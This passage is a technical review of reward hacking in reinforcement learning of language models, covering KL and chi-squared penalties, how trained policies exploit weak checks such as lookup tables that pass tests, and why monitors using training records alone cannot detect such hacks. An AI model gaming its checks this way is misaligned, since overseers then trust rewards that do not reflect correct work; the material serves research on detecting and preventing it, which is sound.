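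| Threshold t | Responses above t after training | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

Because the text of a language model's response determines its reward, Kwa and colleagues can turn the change in rewards into an actual policy. They also show that if the true reward V is light-tailed, its average can't move far when KL is small. Together, these results mean the proxy reward can grow without limit while KL approaches zero and the true reward is no better than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

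The theorem describes a milder failure than the name suggests. In the last row, only one response in 10,000 is a hack, and the true reward hasn't fallen. The problem is that training hasn't improved the true reward either, although the reward curve shows a large gain. An earlier forum version of the argument, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, which makes it hard to detect from samples. A commenter objected that training would have to encounter the extreme rewards to reinforce them, so anyone checking the reward log for outliers would find them. The post's author accepted the point for present methods and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training in which people can't inspect the rewards. The objection suggests an easy precaution for engineers today, which is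 to log the largest rewards as well as the average.

Also, the theorem shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which could still improve the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further without increasing KL by making its rare hacks more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere.

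If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But independence is a strong assumption. If the proxy's errors vary widely for mediocre responses and vanish for excellent ones, selecting for a very high proxy reward mostly yields mediocre responses with large errors, even though no tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why over-optimisation still occurs in experiments with apparently light-tailed reward models.

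They measured the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with the Pythia model, and the rewards looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model also looked roughly normal, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

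Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would mean a KL of 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or about 13.35 nats, and would raise the average reward by only 0.026. KL is a strong defence against hacks like this one, which a language model would almost never write, but it is much weaker against hacks in fluent text or ordinary code. For example, a lookup table with a one-in-a-million probability has a log-probability of −13.8, so a policy could use it in 1% of responses with a KL of 0.08 nats.

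The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards don't strictly prove light-tailed errors. According to the forum version, heavier tails are likely in open-ended tasks, such as those where an agent earns reward in proportion to its wealth or can exploit a bug in a physics simulator to reach values thousands of times above normal. A bounded reward rules out unlimited gains, so this form of catastrophic Goodhart can't occur under the 0-or-1 checks common in RLVR. The basic bound still applies there, so the hacking it permits is still possible.

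The forum version also suggests capping the factor by which any response's probability can increase. With a cap of k, the hack rate can't exceed k times q, however large the rewards are. The same cap limits the success rate on a hard problem to k times its starting value.

### A guarantee from chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a different measure of distance that does guarantee something about true reward. They first define reward hacking relative to the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes cases such as training on the negative of the true reward, which would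 give terrible results but does not involve a proxy in this sense.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a car trained to maximise average speed learns to stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it, because traffic on the highway then flows freely. The average speed goes up, but the blocked drivers never finish their commutes. The correlation breaks down because human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp, so the proxy's designers had no reason to consider it.

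The guarantee uses chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1.

Let G_true and G_proxy be the trained policy's gains over the reference policy in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

G_true ≥ (1/r) · [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Then proxy − r · true has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference policy to the trained one changes any quantity's mean by at most √(variance × χ²). So G_proxy − r · G_true is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the result.

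Suppose r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the true reward must have risen by at least (2 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the lower limit is −1.25, so the true reward could have fallen by as much as 1.25 standard deviations. An engineer can compute this limit after estimating r from an audit of reference responses.

KL increases with the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, while chi-squared increases with the ratio itself. If a policy commits a hack half the time, reducing the hack's starting probability from one in a thousand to one in a million increases the minimum KL from 2.8 to 6.2 nats, but increases chi-squared from about 250 to about 250,000. In the power-law example, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to about 10 million as KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0024, so a limit on chi-squared would rule out policies that a limit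 on KL allows.

The guarantee covers the average true reward, not the hack rate, so a policy could satisfy it while hacking on some prompts and improving on others. It doesn't apply if the trained policy does anything that the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side positive, so requiring a guaranteed improvement would keep training at the reference policy.

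### Why small changes at each step can add up

In tasks with many steps, the choice of distributions to compare also matters. Engineers usually compare action distributions, which describe what each policy would do next in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there. They prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee that true reward won't fall. This holds for KL, chi-squared and a wide family of similar measures, no matter how the penalty scales with the divergence.

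Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. An agent in the good state can stay or move to the bad one, which it can never leave. The reference policy has a 1% chance of moving at each step, and the hacking policy has a 2% chance. The KL between these choices is only 0.004 nats, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of the discounted time in these two states rises from a half to two-thirds. The average KL per step is small despite this change, just as the average KL per token can be small when the KL per response is large.

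For a chat model that answers one prompt with one response, KL per response already covers the whole text, so comparing occupancy measures instead is equivalent. The only remaining choice is between KL and chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### How the penalties compared in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy reward is higher for cheaper treatment, a chat model, and a small grid where a robot is meant to water tomatoes but can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. They trained five runs at each penalty strength. The table shows the median true reward at the best strength, where higher is better.

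| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chat model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | equivalent to actions | 6.86 |
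| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | equivalent to actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Policies trained without a penalty hacked severely in every environment, and every penalty in the table prevented most of the damage. For the insulin controller, nearly all of the improvement came from switching the penalty from actions to occupancy, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the pandemic simulator, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on a simpler occupancy measure that records only the states a policy visits.

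The chat experiment is the most relevant to language models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13 points, less than the spread between KL runs, but it was more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the reference policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%. One of the five KL runs had hacked its reward at the best KL setting available. Chi-squared also beat the reference policy at five of the nine penalty strengths, while KL did so at two.

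These results have two weaknesses as evidence about KL. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a real team can't do. They also put the r − ln r − 1 estimator of KL directly into the chat model's training loss, which Verma warns against. On fresh samples, the estimator's average gradient is the gradient of *forward* KL, even though its value estimates reverse KL. The experiment may therefore understate what a correctly implemented reverse KL penalty can do.

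### When the reference policy is poor

All of these penalties keep the trained policy near the reference policy, which helps only if the reference policy is good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that divergence penalties work for chat models because the reference policy is already good, and they study tasks where no such policy is available.

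Their alternative keeps the proxy reward but learns a correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's. They use these preferences mainly to lower the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated. They tested the method on the same traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, in some cases with weaker reference policies, such as one that had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. Policies trained on the corrected rewards beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and also beat policies trained on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence penalties. The method still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

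The comparison isn't entirely even, because the repair method uses new information about the true reward and the plain divergence penalty doesn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested versions that combined a divergence penalty with new preferences, and the repair method matched or beat those too. But they averaged over only three runs and generated the preferences from the known true reward, which is much more reliable than human raters.

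The objection applies more strongly to chi-squared than to KL. If the reference policy finds an excellent solution once in a million attempts, a policy that finds it half the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, the same as for an equally rare hack. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is close to optimal, their bound also limits how far the trained policy can be from optimal. That is reassuring for small refinements to a good model, but when training is meant to teach a model things it can hardly do yet, a tight limit on chi-squared could block the learning as well as the hacks.

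### Which direction registers a new hack

Li and colleagues show why the direction of KL matters for detecting hacks. Suppose training produces a new kind of hack in a fraction ε of responses and leaves the reference policy's behaviour unchanged in the rest. Every response then has at least 1 − ε times its old probability, so the ratio of old to new probability never exceeds 1/(1 − ε). Forward KL averages the log of this ratio over the reference policy's responses, so it can't exceed −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.051 nats when ε is 5%. This limit doesn't depend on how rare the hack was before training.

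Reverse KL has no such limit. By the data-processing bound, a hack that reaches 5% of responses requires at least 0.15 nats if its starting probability was one in a thousand, 0.49 nats if it was one in a million, and 1.2 nats if it was one in a trillion.

Even so, harmless changes make reverse KL hard to interpret. Li and colleagues simulated this with a bell curve for the reference policy and a small second peak, six standard deviations away, for the hack. With 5% of the probability in the second peak, forward KL was 0.05 nats and reverse KL was 0.70. They then shifted the main curve by half a standard deviation to represent harmless drift. Reverse KL was 0.82 nats with the hack and 0.12 without it. However, a harmless shift of 1.28 standard deviations would also give 0.82 nats with no hack, so people can use reverse KL to detect the hack only if they already know how much harmless drift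 to expect.

One way around this is to compute KL in both directions and subtract. A pure shift of the curve affects both equally, so the difference is zero without the hack. With the hack, it was 0.65 nats for small shifts and still 0.57 for a shift of two standard deviations. But Li and colleagues note that a change in entropy also makes the two directions differ, and entropy often changes during reinforcement learning. In their example of a policy that drops one of its two original modes, forward KL is 8.3 nats and reverse KL is 0.69. If a policy narrowed in this way while learning a hack, the narrowing could hide the difference due to the hack.

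They also tested both directions on trained models. They trained separate copies of two Qwen3 models for 300 steps, each on a single reward. One copy of each model received reward for correct answers, and the others for something easy to exploit, such as answers under 200 tokens, negative final answers to maths problems, or programs that exit within 3 milliseconds. The table shows KL per token, with the exploitable reward first and correctness second.

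| Model and exploitable reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answers | 3.47 vs 0.29 | 0.16 vs 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 vs 0.18 | 0.36 vs 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instant exit | 1.11 vs 0.069 | 0.50 vs 0.097 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 4.18 vs 1.01 | 0.15 vs 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 1.46 vs 0.52 | 0.60 vs 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, instant exit | 0.82 vs 0.040 | 0.50 vs 0.038 |

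Reverse KL was higher for the exploitable reward in every row, and in two further comparisons with a reward for fast programs. Forward KL did not separate the rewards for short answers on the smaller model, and ranked them in the wrong order on the larger one. This is evidence that reverse KL can rank runs by how much they hack under favourable conditions. Here, each pair of runs shared a starting model and a training length, and the exploitable rewards led to crude hacks.

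The result also depends on whether KL is measured per token or per response. Li and colleagues divide by response length because a copy trained for brevity may end up writing nine tokens while the one trained for correctness writes hundreds. The smaller model's 3.47 nats per token after brevity training comes to about 31 nats per response at nine tokens, while the correctness copy's 0.29 comes to about 87 at 300 tokens. Measured per response, the correctness copy would have moved much further from the reference, and an engineer who chose the run with the lower KL would have picked the one that hacked the reward.

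Li and colleagues use per-token KL to decide which reward to trust when combining several, though they state that low drift doesn't guarantee a good reward. Their method assumes that hacks are rare under the reference policy. In their simplified model, a policy that settles on one behaviour has a reverse KL of ln(1/q), where q is the probability of that behaviour under the reference policy. The reward with the lowest KL is therefore the one whose favoured behaviour was most common under the reference policy. If that behaviour is a hack, the method will select the wrong reward.

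However, training sometimes moves a model further than a hack requires. The smaller Qwen3 model already wrote programs that exited within 3 milliseconds 64% of the time. Raising that to 100% requires as little as 0.44 nats per response, yet the copy trained for instant exit moved 1.11 nats per *token*. Even with this extra movement to penalize, a KL penalty did little to separate hacking from learning. When Li and colleagues trained the models on correctness and brevity together, a beta of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse into short, wrong answers, and a beta of 1 kept the models from learning the task.

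## What training records can reveal about accepted errors

Many policies have the same KL, but training ends at only one of them. With a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the policy that maximizes the training objective, including its mix of correct solutions and hacks. Assume that an automatic check gives a reward of 1 to every correct response and to some wrong ones, which are the hacks. It gives 0 to everything else.

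### The mix of accepted responses at the optimum

Let r(y) be the reward for response y, Q the reference policy and beta the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus beta · KL(P ‖ Q). The best policy is

P*(y) = Q(y) · e^(r(y)/beta) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into KL(P ‖ P*) and rearranging shows that any policy P scores beta · ln Z − beta · KL(P ‖ P*) on the objective. Only the last term depends on P. It is zero when P = P* and negative otherwise.

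Any two responses that the check accepts have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, e^(1/beta)/Z, and the odds between them stay the same. If the reference policy writes lookup tables as often as correct solutions, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of beta. The hack share on each prompt therefore does not change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this filtering, because the optimal policy produces accepted responses more often without changing their proportions.

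On the prime-number prompt, the reference policy solves the task 10% of the time and writes a lookup table 10% of the time. The optimal policies for this prompt are as follows.

| Beta | Responses that pass | KL (nats) | Hack rate | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 | 49% | 50% |
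| 0.1 | almost 100% | 1.61 | 50% | 50% |

The hack rate rises fivefold because five times as many responses pass, and half of those are still lookup tables. Correct solutions also rise from 10% to 50%. None of these policies is reward hacking under the strict definition, which requires the true reward to fall, even though half of the last policy's responses are useless.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that the optimal policy reaches its pass rate at the lowest possible KL. That minimum is the data-processing bound, applied to passing responses instead of hacks, so it depends only on the pass rates before and after training. Suppose better tests rejected most lookup tables, but the reference policy still passed 20% of the time, with passing lookup tables making up 1% of its responses and correct solutions 19%. The first three columns of the table would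 stay the same, but every hack rate would be a tenth as high. An engineer who already had the two pass rates would learn nothing more from KL.

As beta approaches zero, the optimal policy passes almost every time, so it must diverge more from the reference policy on prompts the reference policy passed less often. At the optimum, KL is therefore high on prompts the reference policy rarely passed, whether the new passes are solutions or hacks.

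The invariance holds for each prompt separately, so an audit that pools prompts can miss it. Suppose the reference policy passes an easy prompt 80% of the time and a hard prompt 10% of the time, and hacks make up 5% of accepted responses on the easy prompt and 50% on the hard one. Across both prompts, 10% of accepted responses are hacks. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100% without changing either prompt's hack share, the pooled share rises to about 27.5%, because the hard prompt now supplies about half of the accepted responses. Li, Pandey and Chen calculate that filtering alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they average the per-prompt shares instead.

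### How shared weights change the mix

Real training takes gradient steps that may never reach this optimum, and many teams have dropped the KL term. In either case, the relative odds of accepted responses can change. Li, Pandey and Chen show that, even for a single prompt, plain gradient ascent favours whichever accepted response is already more common. Dymetman adds that a language model may be unable to represent the optimal policy but can easily learn to repeat one accepted response. With a weak penalty, training therefore tends to collapse onto a few accepted responses, which may be hacks.

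Li, Pandey and Chen study another cause, which is that all prompts share the same weights. Their task has 64 multiplication prompts, with factors from 2 to 9, and 100 possible two-digit answers, so it is small enough to compute every probability exactly. The policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the check accepts the correct product and one wrong answer. The experiment varies how many prompts have the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64. Each prompt still has one accepted wrong answer, so the false-positive rate (the fraction of wrong answers that the check accepts) stays at 1 in 99.

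Before training, the model was right 44% of the time and its average hack share was 12.8%. After 400 steps without a KL penalty, the results at the two extremes, averaged over ten random seeds, were:

| | Each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | One wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Hack share | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Correct answers | 97.4% | 84.0% |

Suppose the check accepts 37 as the answer to one prompt and rejects it on the other 63. Whenever the model answers 37 on one of those 63, training makes that answer less likely. Because all the prompts share the same weights, 37 also becomes less likely on the prompt where the check accepts it. If the check accepts 37 on every prompt, no rejections make it less likely.

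A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Training pushes a response up or down by its reward minus the prompt's average reward, which is the pass rate V. Suppose V is the same on every prompt and the model gives the wrong answer equally often everywhere. If a fraction u of prompts accept it, the net push is proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A wrong answer that is accepted on 60% of prompts would therefore become more common until the pass rate reached 60%, then less common. This describes only one of the forces involved, and Li, Pandey and Chen found that the others were about as large.

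To test whether sharing one transformer across prompts was responsible, they gave each prompt its own copy. The hack share then hardly depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

The average of 16.0% is less reliable than it looks. The ten runs ended with hack shares between 2% and 56%, and the median, 11%, was below the starting value. These runs used the smallest learning rate that came close to the best reward. At the next higher learning rate, the shared error became more common in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while isolated errors still became rarer. At the two highest learning rates, even isolated errors became more common. The more reliable finding is that shared errors ended up more common than isolated ones at every learning rate where training converged, including with other optimisers.

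A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards filtering. When the wrong answers were isolated, training suppressed hacks, but raising beta to 0.3 undid this benefit, returning the hack share to its starting value of 12.8% and cutting accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty must also have prevented some passes, because a model that always passed with that hack share would be right about 87% of the time. The policy held closer to the reference had roughly five times the hack share of the one that was free to move, so choosing the policy with lower KL would have been a mistake. The same pull could help if training would otherwise make a widely shared hack dominant.

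The reward was not a better guide. In another test, they compared two ways of repairing the check. Both removed the same number of errors, but one targeted an error common to all prompts and the other targeted isolated ones. Accuracy differed between the two repairs by 8 points at the usual learning rate and by 38 points at a higher one, yet the proxy reward was at least 0.973 in every case.

This is a toy model, and its designers planted the wrong answers during earlier supervised training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, using the original tests as the reward. These tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang counted the rewarded programs that failed a separate suite of around a hundred tests per task. Their share stayed about the same over 400 training steps with no KL term, and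 the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. This looks more like filtering than like either extreme of the multiplication experiment, at least for a small model and a short run.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

A growing hack share doesn't always make a model worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does. Let p be the fraction of responses that pass and q the hack share, so the fraction of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p changes by a small amount dp and q by dq, the fraction of correct responses changes by

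(1 − q) · dp − p · dq.

The term with dp is the gain from more responses passing, and the term with dq is the loss from a larger share of hacks among them. When dp is positive, reward rises, but correctness falls if p · dq is larger than (1 − q) · dp. Suppose 60% of responses pass (p) and 20% of those are hacks (q), so 48% of all responses are correct. If the pass rate then rises to 65%, correctness falls only if the hack share goes above about 26%. Under filtering, each prompt's hack share is constant, so correctness can't fall.

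Moya and colleagues also show how hacking can reinforce itself. Each update combines the direction that makes correct responses more likely with the direction that makes hacks more likely, weighted by how common each is among the accepted responses, so more common hacks have more influence on the next update. The changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also favour or disfavour hacks, which would strengthen or weaken this effect. In small simulations that all began with two-thirds of responses passing, the reward rose every time. Correctness rose throughout when the initial hack share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

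### Why no monitor can find the hacks from the record alone

Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor, however clever, can't in general tell these cases apart, even with a complete record of prompts, sampled responses, verdicts, model weights, probabilities and gradients. Anyone with this record can compute KL, so KL can't in general tell them apart either.

The proof compares two versions of one training run with the same prompts, check, starting model, training program and random numbers. In version A, every accepted response is correct, while in version B, some are wrong.

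Both records are identical at the start. Suppose they are still identical after some number of steps. The training program uses only the record and the random numbers, so in both versions it picks the same prompt and samples the same response. The check returns the same verdict, the program makes the same update, and both records gain the same entry. The records therefore remain identical after every step.

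A monitor that uses only the record must then produce the same output for both versions, so it either raises a false alarm in version A or misses the hacks in version B. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the records still have the same distribution. An alarm that catches the hacks in version B 90% of the time would also go off 90% of the time in version A.

In Version A of the prime-number prompt, the designers only ever wanted a function that works for n = 1, 5 and 10, so the lookup table is a correct answer. The argument relies only on the fact that nothing in the training run depends on what the designers wanted, so it doesn't matter that this version may sound contrived.

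Knowing that hacks exist doesn't solve the problem either. However the accepted responses divide into correct ones and hacks, the record would be the same if the two groups were swapped. A monitor that labels a response correctly in one case therefore labels it wrongly in the other, and an update that makes hacks rarer in one case makes correct responses rarer in the other. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct responses.

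This also applies to a KL penalty. Moya and colleagues show that under exact gradient ascent from the reference policy, the penalty keeps KL below (1 − p₀)/beta, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. With p₀ at 50% and a beta of 0.1, the limit is 5 nats. That limit restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and it is too loose for Pinsker's inequality alone to rule out any hack rate.

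### What a few audits add

Moya and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberately weak check. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, but the check covers only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt includes a hint that has those two digits right and earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint is a hack. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacking and rejected examples, then for 20 rounds without a KL penalty using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

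They compared this with a version that audited some or all of the accepted responses. The training program uses the hacks found in the audits to estimate which change in the weights would make hacks more common. It removes the part of that change that would also affect the pass rate, then moves the weights in the direction opposite to the rest. If the pass rate keeps rising as before while hacks become rarer, correct responses must become more common. When the program audits only a random sample, it gives each discovered hack more influence (four times as much if it audits a quarter of the responses) so that the estimate is right on average.

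The results on new prompts, averaged over five seeds, were:

| | Pass the check | Correct | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

All three trained versions pass the check about 99% of the time, although the one trained with GRPO alone is almost always wrong and the other two are almost always right. KL from the starting model might not have separated them either. The rates in the table imply a KL of at least 0.80 nats for GRPO alone and at least 1.04 nats for the version with full audits. The minimum is higher for the correct version, but the actual values could come in either order.

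The quarter-audit version needed only 72 labels per run on average. A simpler correction, without the step that protects the pass rate, reached the same accuracy more slowly. Both had perfect labels and a hack that was easy to recognise, so the conditions were close to ideal.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

The proof covers every labelling of the accepted responses that agrees with the check's verdicts, including labellings that nobody would believe. Someone who reads the lookup table and knows what a prime number is can rule out version A immediately. The training record contains the response but not the knowledge needed to judge it. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may succeed on a particular task and that knowledge of the task can remove the obstacle.

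Sometimes a program can apply that knowledge. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to test answer checkers without human labels, by editing a known correct answer in a way that must change its meaning and then submitting it. If the checker accepts the edited answer, it has made an error. This test can reveal weaknesses in the checker, but not whether a policy has learned to exploit them.

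Auditing a policy's own output can show how often accepted answers are wrong. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where models look for counterexamples to mathematical statements, one of the researchers judged 101 accepted outputs and confirmed 99. That puts the hack share at about 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%. More logging alone could not have supplied this estimate, because it depends on judging correctness.

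Audits can also help before training begins. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged tasks where some passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. During training, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was about 44 percentage points higher on flagged tasks than on clean ones. But the larger suite was an imperfect audit, since Zhang could confirm errors in only 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it.

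An early audit can also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. The review warns that audits on fixed outputs may therefore understate the errors a policy can exploit, though nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

Past experience is another kind of outside knowledge, and the kind that could make KL useful as an alarm. If audits of earlier runs had shown that hacking usually came with a KL spike, a spike in a similar new run would be evidence of hacking. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns guarantees that hold under every possible labelling. But it does mean the evidence has to come from runs where someone checked the answers, just as trust in a medical surrogate has to come from trials that also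 measured the true endpoint.

### KL as a certificate

The data-processing bound already needs the reference policy's hack rate, which has to come from outside the record. With the pass rates as well, an engineer can get a tighter limit from KL. Some of the KL goes on raising the pass rate, and only the rest can change the mix of accepted responses. Let μ be the pass rate after training, h the hack share before training and h′ the share afterwards. For a single prompt, KL must be at least the minimum for the change in pass rate plus

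μ · [h′ ln(h′/h) + (1 − h′) ln((1 − h′)/(1 − h))].

Suppose the reference policy passes a prompt 20% of the time and an audit finds that 1% of those passes are hacks. After training, the policy always passes and its KL is 2 nats. Reaching that pass rate takes 1.61 nats, and the remaining 0.39 nats could raise the share of hacks among passes to about 19%. The basic bound would allow 43%. If KL were exactly 1.61 nats, the share would have to be 1%, as it is at the optimum.

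That is an improvement, but 19% is still a weak guarantee, and getting it requires an audit of the reference policy. Auditing the trained policy is more direct. If 300 randomly chosen accepted responses contained no hacks, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that hacks make up less than 1% of accepted responses, without measuring KL.

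## Experiments with a stand-in for the true reward

Measuring how true reward changes as KL grows requires scoring responses from many checkpoints of many runs. This is slow and expensive with human raters because the differences are often small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human raters and defined its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised policies against the smaller models. Several later experiments on over-optimisation copy this design.

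### The gold-model experiment

The large reward model, or gold model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and labeled the one with the higher gold model score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, and they repeated some runs with a 6-billion-parameter policy.

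The experiments optimised the policy against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is returned. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes how likely each response is to be returned, so it produces a new policy with its own KL divergence from the reference.

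That KL has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random response is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has a probability density of n·u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of that density over the responses that best-of-n picks:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. For n = 60,000, the largest value in the experiment, it gives 10.0 nats, so sampling sixty times as much adds only about 4 nats.

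Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the n samples all differ and that no scores tie. If the reference policy gives one of two answers, each half the time, then even best-of-1000 sampling has a KL of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula should be close to the true KL for long, open-ended responses, which rarely repeat, but it can be well above it with a pass-or-fail reward, where many scores tie. If 20% of responses pass and ties are broken at random, KL can't exceed 1.61 nats for any n.

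### A curve with a peak

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises and then falls as KL grows. They wrote it as a function of d, the square root of KL, with the starting policy's average score as zero:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are positive constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient beta). Each method has its own fitted values, which also depend on the proxy.

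The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1). According to the formulas, the gold score falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

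Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small KL, and they kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d after the gold score had started to fall.

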